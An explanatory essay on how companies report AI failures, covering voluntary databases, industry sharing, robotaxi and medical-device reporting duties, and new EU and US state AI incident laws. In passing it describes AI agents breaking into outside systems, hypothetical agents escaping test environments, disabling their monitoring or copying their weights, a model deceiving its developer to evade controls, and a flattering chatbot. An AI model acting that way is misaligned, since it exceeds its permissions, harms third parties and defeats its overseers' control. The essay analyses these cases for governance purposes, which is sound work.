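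Companies' silence is unsurprising, because the database can't waive a fine, stop a lawsuit or keep a company's statement out of court. Its titles are full of "reportedly" and "allegedly", and McGregor wants it to be part of a system of "blameless incident reporting", but a company that explained its own failure there would still be adding a signed account to a public record that already names it. McGregor thinks fear of lawsuits explains much of the silence.

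The database lets people submit reports anonymously. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve reporting systems and found that only three allow this. However, most submissions to the database are links to public articles, so anonymity mainly protects people who have little to fear. An engineer who knew about an unreported failure would need a way to describe it without identifying the company or project, and the form isn't designed for that.

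### What AI developers share with each other

Developers may be more candid in private. In March 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share safety information, which they have since piloted among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It covers three categories:

- vulnerabilities and other flaws, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards;
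- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Suppose Anthropic discovers a jailbreak that also works on other companies' models. It can tell OpenAI, which may use the information only for nine listed purposes, including testing its models, improving its safeguards, planning its response to incidents and fixing its own systems. OpenAI may not use it to tell customers that Anthropic's model is unsafe. The Forum also set up a legal framework to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, which might otherwise make lawyers wary of meetings between competitors.

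These terms address commercial fears better than legal ones. A contract between companies can't prevent a regulator from investigating or a court from ordering one of them to hand over documents. The Forum recognises part of this problem and warns governments not to let participation in a sharing scheme trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less.

The categories are also narrower than they look, and a robotaxi crash or a wrong diagnosis would probably fall outside all three. The Medicare breach might count as evidence of a dangerous capability, since the agent had broken into a government system without help. But OpenAI could have left out Australia and told the other members only that its agents had become better at finding weaknesses in websites. The agreement covers what models can do and how people can attack them, and a company can share both without admitting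 that it has harmed anyone.

The Forum says the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. That is plausible, because developers have a reason to cooperate when the same jailbreak works on several of their models. But the Forum gives no examples and doesn't say how many items companies shared, which companies shared them or how soon after discovery. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, reviewed the agreement in November 2025 and found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used. It found no public evidence that xAI, which is not among the six companies in the pilot, systematically shared information about incidents with others in the industry.

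The institute also listed what companies publish voluntarily. OpenAI has issued reports on malicious uses of its models since February 2024, and Anthropic and Google have published similar ones. The reports describe how scammers, hackers and governments misused a model and how the company stopped them. They can be detailed and useful, but like the cyber threat indicators that US companies share under the 2015 act, they mostly concern other people's wrongdoing.

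In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and published an account of what had happened. Users had already complained and posted examples online, so OpenAI had little chance of hiding the problem. The earlier formula predicts disclosure in cases like this one, but it is much less useful for predicting what companies do when nobody outside has noticed a failure.

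### MITRE's exchange

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, offers an exchange for a wider range of organisations. It announced the exchange, called the AI Incident Sharing initiative, in October 2024 after working with more than 15 companies (MITRE, 2024). The initiative accepts reports of accidents as well as attacks, so in principle a bank could report that its own AI agent had deleted customers' records.

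A company that submits a report to MITRE joins the group that receives other members' reports, according to IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024). This gives it a direct benefit from reporting that the AI Incident Database can't offer, because anyone can read that database for free. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes the participants as trusted contributors who provide and receive anonymised data. MITRE's form didn't allow anonymous submissions, according to the survey by Longpre and colleagues, so the scheme is confidential, like ASRS.

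Like NASA, MITRE also can't punish those who report to it. But the FAA backs NASA's promise by barring the use of reports as evidence and waiving penalties, whereas MITRE can only hide a company's name. A company worried about a lawsuit would still have to write down what went wrong, and a court might order it to hand over its copy.

The form is also long. Longpre and colleagues counted 53 fields, 15 of them compulsory, compared with 19 fields at the AI Incident Database. The extra detail could make each report more useful, but it gives engineers more work and lawyers more to check. MITRE built the scheme on a standard format for exchanging information about cyberattacks, which is better suited to reporting a stolen model than a chatbot that gives a patient dangerous advice.

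No count of submissions to MITRE's exchange appears to be public, so it may have received hundreds of reports or very few. Outsiders know that use of the federal government's system for sharing cyber threats collapsed only because a count for that system was published.

### Confidential reports from hospitals

Hospitals are in a better legal position than most other organizations that deploy AI. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI use with the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies. The guidance recommended that hospitals report safety events involving AI voluntarily and confidentially.

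A hospital can report AI failures to a patient safety organisation, which gives the hospital's analysis a legal privilege that AI developers lack. If an AI tool fails to flag bleeding on a brain scan and a radiologist notices it in time, the hospital can send the organisation an analysis of the near miss. The organisation can then remove the names and warn other hospitals that use the same tool. Manufacturers must separately report faulty devices to the US drug regulator.

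Privilege won't help if nobody recognises the event as an AI failure. Hospital staff already fail to report most harmful events, often because they don't think of them as reportable, and AI could make this worse. A radiologist who catches a bleed that the software missed may regard checking the software as a normal part of the job and never report the miss. A doctor who follows a bad recommendation may not know that an AI system produced it.

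There seems to be no public count of the AI events hospitals have reported since the guidance came out, or of the hospitals that have set up a process for reporting them. The guidance is voluntary, so we can infer little from its publication about what hospitals do.

### Reports from outside researchers

People who test other companies' systems usually have no failure of their own to disclose, but they may not know where to report what they find. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and found that many AI researchers didn't know about existing channels, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone who found a flaw in several companies' models had to fill in a different form for each. In June 2026 Longpre's group presented FLARE-AI, an open-source form with only six compulsory fields. Researchers can use it to send one report to several developers and databases,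 or download the report without sending it to anyone. It should save researchers time and may uncover flaws that companies would have kept quiet about. Easier reporting by outsiders makes detection more likely, but it doesn't necessarily make companies feel safe enough to report their own failures.

### How to find out whether confidentiality works

After eight years of the AI Incident Database, we can be fairly confident that an open invitation and a blameless tone are not enough to get companies to report. Confidentiality might not have changed their minds either, because it would remove only some of their possible reasons for staying away from a public website.

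The private exchanges could provide better evidence without disclosing confidential information. NASA keeps reporters' names secret but publishes how many reports ASRS receives. The Frontier Model Forum could likewise publish how many items its members share each quarter, how many of those describe a failure of the contributor's own system, and how long members typically take to share an item after discovering it. With only six companies in the pilot, figures for each company might reveal too much, but combined totals would be much less likely to.

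An increase in reports could mean more failures rather than more disclosure. A stronger test would start with failures revealed by other means, such as a victim's logs, a lawsuit or a leak. Someone with access to the confidential reports could then check whether the company had already reported each failure, and how completely. The US health department's inspector general tested hospitals' reporting systems in a similar way. This test would miss failures that never come to light, which are the ones that most need confidentiality.

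The exchanges also accept reports from organisations, so we can't tell from them what individual engineers would disclose. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) suggested a channel that would remove identifying details so that engineers and whistleblowers could describe failures without fear of reprisals. Protection has worked best for pilots and air traffic controllers who report as individuals, so such a channel would be a closer test of the aviation model than anything AI companies have tried.

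## What compulsory reporting has produced for self-driving cars and medical AI

Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies that run robotaxis to report serious crashes. Makers of medical devices that use AI have a similar duty to report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The resulting reports are the longest-running records of AI failures that companies must disclose by law.

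### Who has to report a crash

NHTSA's requirement, the Standing General Order, applies only to the manufacturers and operators it names, of which there were 106 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026). It covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a human watches the road. A crash is reportable only if the system was in use at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. The table gives the current deadlines from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

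| Crash | Automated driving | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the vehicle struck something or was the only one involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

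The deadline runs from when the company has notice of the crash, which can come from the car's own data, a news story or a customer's unverified complaint. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139m for a related series of violations.

NHTSA sees the full reports and publishes them. Companies can ask it to withhold only three items from the public as confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of what happened.

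The order originally gave companies one day to report a serious crash. An amendment in August 2021 introduced a new filing website, and another in 2023 allowed five days for less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). In 2025 NHTSA allowed five days for serious crashes too. Its staff often took several days to follow up, and most companies already contacted the agency directly after a particularly noteworthy crash.

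The 2025 amendment also ended most duplicate reports. Previously, if one company's software was driving another company's vehicle in a crash, both might have to report it. Now one report is enough unless the companies have materially different information. NHTSA found that duplicates had little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion. This is a practical objection to copying Denmark's double reporting duty for AI developers and deployers, though NHTSA doesn't discuss whether a second report makes the first company report more honestly.

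### What companies have filed

Companies had filed 3,773 reports about automated driving systems by August 2026. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, removed updates, duplicates, parking-lot crashes and cases where the system wasn't verifiably in use, which left 2,668 distinct crashes. Tesla had reported nearly 4,000 driver-assistance crashes, about 85% of the industry's total, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*.

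Most of the self-driving crashes were minor. Of the 2,450 that Jang studied in detail, only 13% involved an airbag deployment or anything worse than a possible injury. Jang also had a language model judge from each narrative whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and it answered "yes" or "maybe" for only about a quarter of the crashes. Without the order, many of the rest might never have appeared in official records. By comparison, companies have volunteered only a handful of official responses to the AI Incident Database.

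The totals, like those from the public trackers, are a poor measure of safety. About two-thirds of the 2,450 crashes happened in 2025 or the first eight months of 2026, but NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) therefore warns against using the counts alone to compare safety.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges that a manufacturer whose cars transmit data after a crash may report more crashes than one that relies on owners to tell it, which also makes companies hard to compare. Tesla's large share may partly reflect its connected cars and the distance they travel. After its first report, a company must pass on new information but needn't look for it. The order therefore requires more of manufacturers that monitor their cars closely, which is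 the same problem economists found with self-auditing.

### Late reports and missing explanations

In August 2025 NHTSA began an audit of Tesla after finding reports that had arrived several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed it, according to Claims Journal (2025). NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), lists 123 suspect reports. In it, NHTSA also asks about crashes that customers had told Tesla about but that Tesla may never have reported.

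At the maximum rate, a single report filed 90 days late could cost about $2.5m, so 123 such reports could easily reach the $139m limit. Tesla's answers were due in November 2025, but NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result. Managers deciding how much to spend on a reliable reporting system will care more about the penalties NHTSA imposes than about the maximum.

Lambert found that Tesla has also withheld the narrative from the public in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost no narratives. Under the order, companies are supposed to mark only the specific passages that are confidential. If a company properly claims confidentiality, NHTSA keeps the material secret until its chief counsel rules on the claim.

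In May 2026, Tesla refiled its reports on 17 robotaxi crashes, making public the narratives it had previously redacted. According to Electrek, a significant portion of the crashes were clearly not Tesla's fault, so Tesla had been withholding information that helped it as well as information that didn't. But in at least two, a remote human operator had been driving. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes how one of these operators drove a car up a kerb and into a metal fence. A reader of the redacted report could easily have blamed the software.

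Even the public narratives are incomplete. Jang compared them with the answers companies gave elsewhere on the same form. An airbag had deployed in 112 crashes, but at least 20 of the narratives didn't mention it. In 512 crashes the form named a police agency, but at least 237 narratives didn't mention the police. The contact points recorded on the form showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes. The language model, which was given only the narratives, classified the self-driving car as the striking vehicle in just 7 of those. Jang thinks its classifications reflected the companies' framing.

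The companies had given NHTSA these facts in other boxes on the form. They disclosed more when answering specific questions than when describing what had happened.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the accident for a side-impact collision and tried to pull over, dragging her 20 feet under the car and severely injuring her (Fortune, 2024).

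Cruise briefed NHTSA, the mayor's office and California officials the next day. Its staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but didn't mention the dragging aloud, according to Cruise's summary of an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Internet problems probably prevented some officials from seeing the whole video, IoT World Today reported. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA and its statement to the press.

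California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. The DMV obtained the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise did mention the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA, as Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out, but by then the DMV had made it public.

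Cruise and General Motors had hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what went wrong. After interviewing 88 employees and contractors and reviewing more than 200,000 documents, the firm concluded that the evidence did not establish any intention to deceive regulators at the briefings. As Smith notes, both companies were Quinn Emanuel's clients, so this conclusion deserves some caution. The firm blamed poor leadership, uncoordinated processes, errors of judgement and an "us versus them" mentality, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise's leaders had been preoccupied with correcting news stories that wrongly blamed the robotaxi, rather than the human driver, for causing the crash. The firm called the DMV's suspension the result of a "self-inflicted wound", according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams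 Cruise leadership*.

Federal prosecutors took a harsher view than the law firm. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The Justice Department deferred the prosecution and would drop the charge if Cruise kept to the agreement. NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5m civil penalty for the incomplete reporting, and California's utilities commission, which also regulates robotaxis, had settled for $112,500. The two views don't necessarily conflict, because the criminal case concerned the written report, while the firm's finding about intent concerned the spoken briefings.

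The three penalties came to about $2.1m, a small part of the damage to Cruise, which also lost its permits and many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024, though it cited cost and competition.

### Whether punishment hid the dragging or exposed it

Fear of punishment may explain why Cruise said so little. Its hostility towards regulators and its admission that the report was meant to influence an investigation both fit this explanation. The DMV could also take Cruise's driverless cars off the road, which was a much greater threat than a fine. But Cruise tried to show officials a video of the dragging, which it probably wouldn't have done if it were determined to hide it. The law firm's account suggests that Cruise's leaders were mainly worried about news coverage, which regulators can't control.

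A blame-free scheme might not have covered the Cruise crash. If it had exclusions like those of ASRS or the EPA's Audit Policy, Cruise would still have had to describe the crash, which badly injured a pedestrian, to the agencies that could punish the company.

The dragging came out because cameras had recorded it and several agencies could compare what Cruise had told them. The fines came months later, so they did not expose the omission. If Cruise had answered to only one regulator, and that regulator's internet connection had failed, the dragging might have taken longer to come out.

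The duty to report mattered more once officials had the video, because it had forced Cruise to put its account in writing. Officials could then show exactly what the company had left out. Prosecutors would have found it much harder to build a case on an omission in a video call.

There is little evidence about whether the Cruise case deterred other companies. NHTSA has remarked that most of them contact it immediately after a noteworthy crash, which would be consistent with deterrence, but it didn't say when they began doing so. NHTSA started its audit of Tesla nine months after Cruise's criminal settlement, though many of the late reports may date from before the settlement. Nobody seems to have compared the completeness of companies' reports before and after the case. Even if it did make companies more careful, it might have done so only for crashes that someone else is likely to investigate.

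### Medical devices that use AI

The FDA keeps reports of problems with medical devices in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. They must also report malfunctions that would likely cause such harm if they recurred, so the scheme covers some near misses. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report, or five if they need to act quickly to prevent substantial harm. Importers and facilities such as hospitals have reporting duties too.

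*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A bioMérieux system for identifying microbes and a DarioHealth blood glucose monitor accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. The paper's text says fewer than five devices accounted for over 98%, but this doesn't match its table, in which the four most-reported product types make up 82%.

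Babic and colleagues suggest that the makers of these products may simply be more diligent about reporting, so the products aren't necessarily the most dangerous. Many of the glucose monitor's reports describe mistakes by users, such as one who had used an expired test strip. Both reports classified as deaths in MAUDE also involved the monitor, but neither indicated that it was responsible. By contrast, a system that relays alarms from patients' heart monitors had only two reports, both describing failures to send emergency alerts to the right people.

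Many reports lack basic facts. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, which is also missing from about 90% of reports on medical devices in general. In 73%, it was unclear whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices overall, and 32% had no date, compared with 22% overall. Manufacturers sometimes tried to find out more and failed. DarioHealth noted that one user had refused to help it troubleshoot, which a larger fine for the company would not have prevented.

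The form also suits software badly because the FDA developed its system for hardware such as stents and artificial hips. If a hip implant breaks, a report about that one patient can describe the failure. But suppose an AI tool gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The tool may have worked properly, since one in five patients with that score should be healthy. If it gives the same score to 100 patients and only 30 of them have the disease, it is clearly overestimating the risk, but nobody could tell that from any single case.

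An AI tool can also become less accurate without a sudden malfunction. A hospital may use it on different kinds of patients from those in its training data, or the relationship between symptoms and disease may change over time. Doctors who find a tool useless may ignore it without complaining to the manufacturer. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months whether they have substantially changed the training data or the conditions in which people use the device. They also want manufacturers to check whether the device treats similar patients alike. Manufacturers would have to look for gradual failures instead of waiting for an injury.

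More recent figures suggest that most AI devices have no reports in the database. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024 and found reports for only 52 of them (6%). The rest could be safe, rarely used, or failing in ways that nobody recognised. Report counts can also understate the number of failures, because manufacturers of 552 of the devices were allowed to group certain malfunctions into summary reports.

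Recalls allow a rough check for missing reports. Of the 43 devices that had been recalled, 29 had no report in the FDA's database. Some of those recalls may have fixed faults before they could endanger anyone, so a report may not have been required. Ren and colleagues also searched by device and manufacturer name, which could miss some reports. Still, a company that recalls a device usually knows about a problem, and someone relying on the database would have seen no warning for two-thirds of these devices.

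### What a legal duty can compel

If regulators know about an event, they can easily tell when a company has left a field blank or missed a deadline. They have a much harder time telling whether a narrative gives the real cause, which the company itself may not know within five days. NHTSA uses most reports to decide what to investigate, and its analysts spend about 15 minutes on a typical one. The fuller explanation of the Cruise crash came from a three-month investigation.

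The Standing General Order almost certainly increased reporting, since NHTSA describes earlier notifications as limited and inconsistent. We can't tell how much of the increase came from the threat of fines, because the order also gave companies a form, a deadline and a definition of a reportable crash. A clear list of reportable events may have been important in Denmark too. Every company named in the order faces the same maximum penalties, so there is no penalty-free group for comparison. Later amendments changed deadlines and reporting thresholds but didn't offer leniency.

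Reports on medical devices don't settle the question either, because manufacturers already had to report problems before most of today's AI devices existed. Crashes on public roads are also harder to hide than many of the failures that newer laws require developers of general AI models to report. In a better test, all companies would still have to report, but regulators would promise some of them not to penalise failures they disclosed promptly and fully. Investigators could then check both groups' reports against video, logs or patients' records. Neither regulator appears to have tried this with AI.

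## What AI incident laws demand and how they treat the company that reports

Unlike the crash and device rules, which cover particular products, a newer group of laws covers developers of general-purpose AI models, which run chatbots and agents. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents since August 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has imposed a similar duty since January 2026. New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027 with laws that use the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

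AI incident laws mostly keep reports secret. This protects companies less than the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) protects pilots, because secrecy limits who can read a report but not how they can use it.

The AI Act imposes two incident-reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models. The table compares both with the state laws.

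| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most powerful general-purpose models | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | The same | Certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception by a model | Essentially the same as California | Essentially the same as California |
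| Near misses | No | No | Only some deception | Only some deception | Only some deception |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 if lives are at risk |
| Who reads it | National regulator | EU AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general and emergency management agency |
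| Public | Regulators must protect confidential information | Same | No; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Annual report from 2028 | Anonymised annual summary |
| Usable against the company | Yes, though notifying can count in its favour | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Maximum fine for silence | Set by national law | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation, large developers only | $1m for a first violation, large developers only | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |

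The table's dates for high-risk systems are not settled. Most of those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Many companies may therefore not have to comply with Article 73 until then.

### Which failures count

Suppose a developer's agent escapes from its test environment, breaks into a hospital's network and copies patients' records, but nobody is hurt. California probably doesn't require the developer to report this. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

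- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

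A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. Copying a hospital's records falls far short of those thresholds. But if the intrusion delayed an operation and the delay harmed a patient, the developer would probably have to report a loss of control.

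Because of the injury requirement, if hackers copied a company's most capable model, the company wouldn't have to report the theft to California until the stolen model had killed or injured someone. The report would then come too late to be much use as a warning.

Only the deception trigger can apply before anyone is hurt, and it leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. If the agent in the hospital example had also disabled its monitoring to hide the escape, the company would have to decide whether this showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A company that wants to stay silent can usually find a reason to decide that it didn't, and outsiders would need its logs to challenge that decision.

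In the EU, the hospital break-in might count as a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, since those rights include privacy. It is less clear whether breaking into a computer system is enough by itself. According to Fischer and Presta, the European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the act, also treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable. Signatories have five days to report such a breach, which can include a model copying its own weights somewhere it shouldn't.

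With narrow definitions, regulators receive fewer trivial reports and companies can more easily tell whether they have to report. But narrow definitions fit poorly with SB 53's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks so that governments can write better policies later. If the law collects reports only of injuries, catastrophes and the most alarming deception, it will produce very little evidence unless things go badly wrong. Fischer and Presta found that no agent breakout reported by the end of November 2026 had clearly met the states' definition.

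### When the deadline starts

How strict a reporting deadline is depends on both its length and when it starts. California gives companies 15 days from "discovering" the incident. Illinois gives them 72 hours from learning enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. In a press release quoted by the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King (2025), New York's governor described that state's deadline as 72 hours from "determining that an incident occurred".

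Suppose a company's engineers notice strange network traffic on 1 March. By 5 March they have good reason to believe that one of their AI agents has caused an injury, and on 20 March they confirm it. In Illinois, the report would be due by 8 March. In New York, it would be due by 23 March if the deadline starts only when the company is sure. In California, it could be due by either 20 March or 4 April, depending on which date counts as the discovery.

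Article 73 of the AI Act requires a company to report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. Without the 15-day limit, a company could delay its report by investigating slowly. The company can send an incomplete report first and fill in the details later.

None of these deadlines starts when the failure happens, so a company that takes months to notice it can still report on time. SB 53 partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they identify critical safety incidents. The state can fine developers for not following their frameworks, but they write the frameworks themselves, so a company that promises less monitoring gives the state fewer commitments to enforce.

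### What a report has to include

An incident report in California must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires the same four items, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

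Neither list includes the cause, the safeguards that failed or the agent's logs. A California developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report but doesn't have to, whereas robotaxi companies must pass on new information. Robotaxi companies have also disclosed more when answering specific questions than in their own narratives. If AI developers behave the same way, a short plain statement will confirm that something happened without explaining much.

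A short report helps the company because it creates less evidence for a lawsuit. The states may get more reports by asking for so little, but they would learn less from each.

### Who reads the reports

ASRS works partly because NASA, which collects the reports, can't punish pilots. California comes closest to copying this. Its reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, while only the attorney general can sue a company for a penalty. The separation is limited because the office can pass reports to other state agencies, the governor, the legislature and the federal government. Before doing so, it must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but it doesn't have to consider the risk that companies will become less willing to report.

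In New York, reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. The office will also enforce parts of the law against large developers, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. In Illinois, companies must report to the attorney general, who is also the only official who can seek penalties under the act, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier. Pilots distrusted the FAA's first reporting programme for much the same reason, even though it offered a waiver, which the Illinois act does not.

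California and New York also let members of the public report incidents. This could help an injured patient or an outside researcher, and it makes staying silent riskier for the company. California's emergency office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

The public will see only summaries. From 2027, California's emergency office must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Illinois's version must leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, officials may have to leave out a lot to avoid revealing which company had an incident.

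No count of the reports received under any of these laws appears to be public yet. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual report as due on 1 January 2027, with none filed so far. The first count could easily be zero because the definition is so narrow. We would learn almost nothing from a zero about whether companies are hiding failures, since most failures wouldn't qualify.

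### Why secrecy is not immunity

SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, so the state will refuse journalists, competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers who ask for a copy. This protects a company from some bad publicity, at least until the report leaks or the incident becomes known another way.

But the exemption doesn't stop anyone from using the facts. Suppose an agent disables a clinic's equipment and a patient is injured. The developer had promised in its safety framework that an employee would approve any agent's access to the internet, and its report admits that nobody did. Three things could follow:

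- The attorney general could seek up to $1m for breaking the framework. Nothing in SB 53 prevents the state from using the company's own report to show this.
- The emergency office could send the report to another agency, which could open its own investigation.
- The patient could sue for negligence and use discovery to demand the company's copy of the report, along with the logs and emails behind it.

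SB 53 provides that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", so complying with it is no defence to the patient's claim. Private citizens can't sue under the Illinois act, but the patient could still bring an ordinary negligence case.

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements they made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A company that gets an early account of a failure wrong may therefore avoid a penalty for the error, but the exemption doesn't cover the failure itself.

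The EU similarly requires regulators to respect the confidentiality of what companies tell them, but lets them use it in investigations and legal proceedings. The one difference is that when regulators decide on a fine under Article 99 of the AI Act, they must consider how they learned of the violation and whether the company notified them of it. This could work like the EPA's discount for facilities that disclose their own violations, except that the EPA tells facilities the size of the discount in advance, while an AI company has to guess how much notification would reduce its fine. Article 99 also doesn't govern fines on developers of general-purpose models, which the Commission sets under a separate article that doesn't mention notification.

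One early case may discourage other developers from reporting incidents. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI reported its agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. The office might have investigated anyway, since the incident was already public, but a lawyer advising a company on a borderline case will notice that a possibly voluntary report led to an investigation.

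Congress has combined compulsory reporting with a bar on using the reports as evidence, though not for AI. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require companies in sectors such as energy and finance to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. Agencies generally can't base enforcement action on information they obtained solely from a report. Plaintiffs can't use the report in court, or documents the company created solely to prepare it, but they can still demand the company's other records. This is close to what Schwarcz and colleagues proposed for cyber investigations.

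Nobody knows yet how well this works, because the duty depends on a detailed rule that was still awaiting White House review on 10 November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). When the rule takes effect, it should provide better evidence than the 2015 act on sharing cyber threats, because companies will report their own incidents rather than other people's attacks.

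### Protection for employees

SB 53 protects some employees much better than it protects their company. A developer can't punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If a fired employee shows that such a report contributed to the firing, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired them anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and to pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

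Large developers must also let these employees report concerns internally and anonymously, and must tell them each month what the company has done in response. Hospital staff and pilots tend to stop reporting when nothing seems to happen, so the monthly updates may matter as much as the anonymity.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Any other engineer who finds a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The report must also reveal a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53, so the law might not protect an employee who reports a near miss at a hospital. And the law protects people who report their employer's conduct, whereas pilots and controllers report their own mistakes. An engineer who admits to misconfiguring a test environment may not have revealed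 a violation or a catastrophic danger.

### What silence costs

SB 53's fine of up to $1m per violation applies only to developers with more than $500m in annual revenue, so the maximum is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller companies that train frontier models have the same duty to report, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

The earlier example put the cost of lawsuits and bad publicity after a disclosure at $3m. Suppose a company that hid a failure would face the same $3m if someone exposed it later, plus a $1m fine under SB 53 for hiding it, and no fine for the failure itself. The expected cost of silence is then *p* × $4m, where *p* is the chance of exposure, so reporting is cheaper only if that chance is above 75%.

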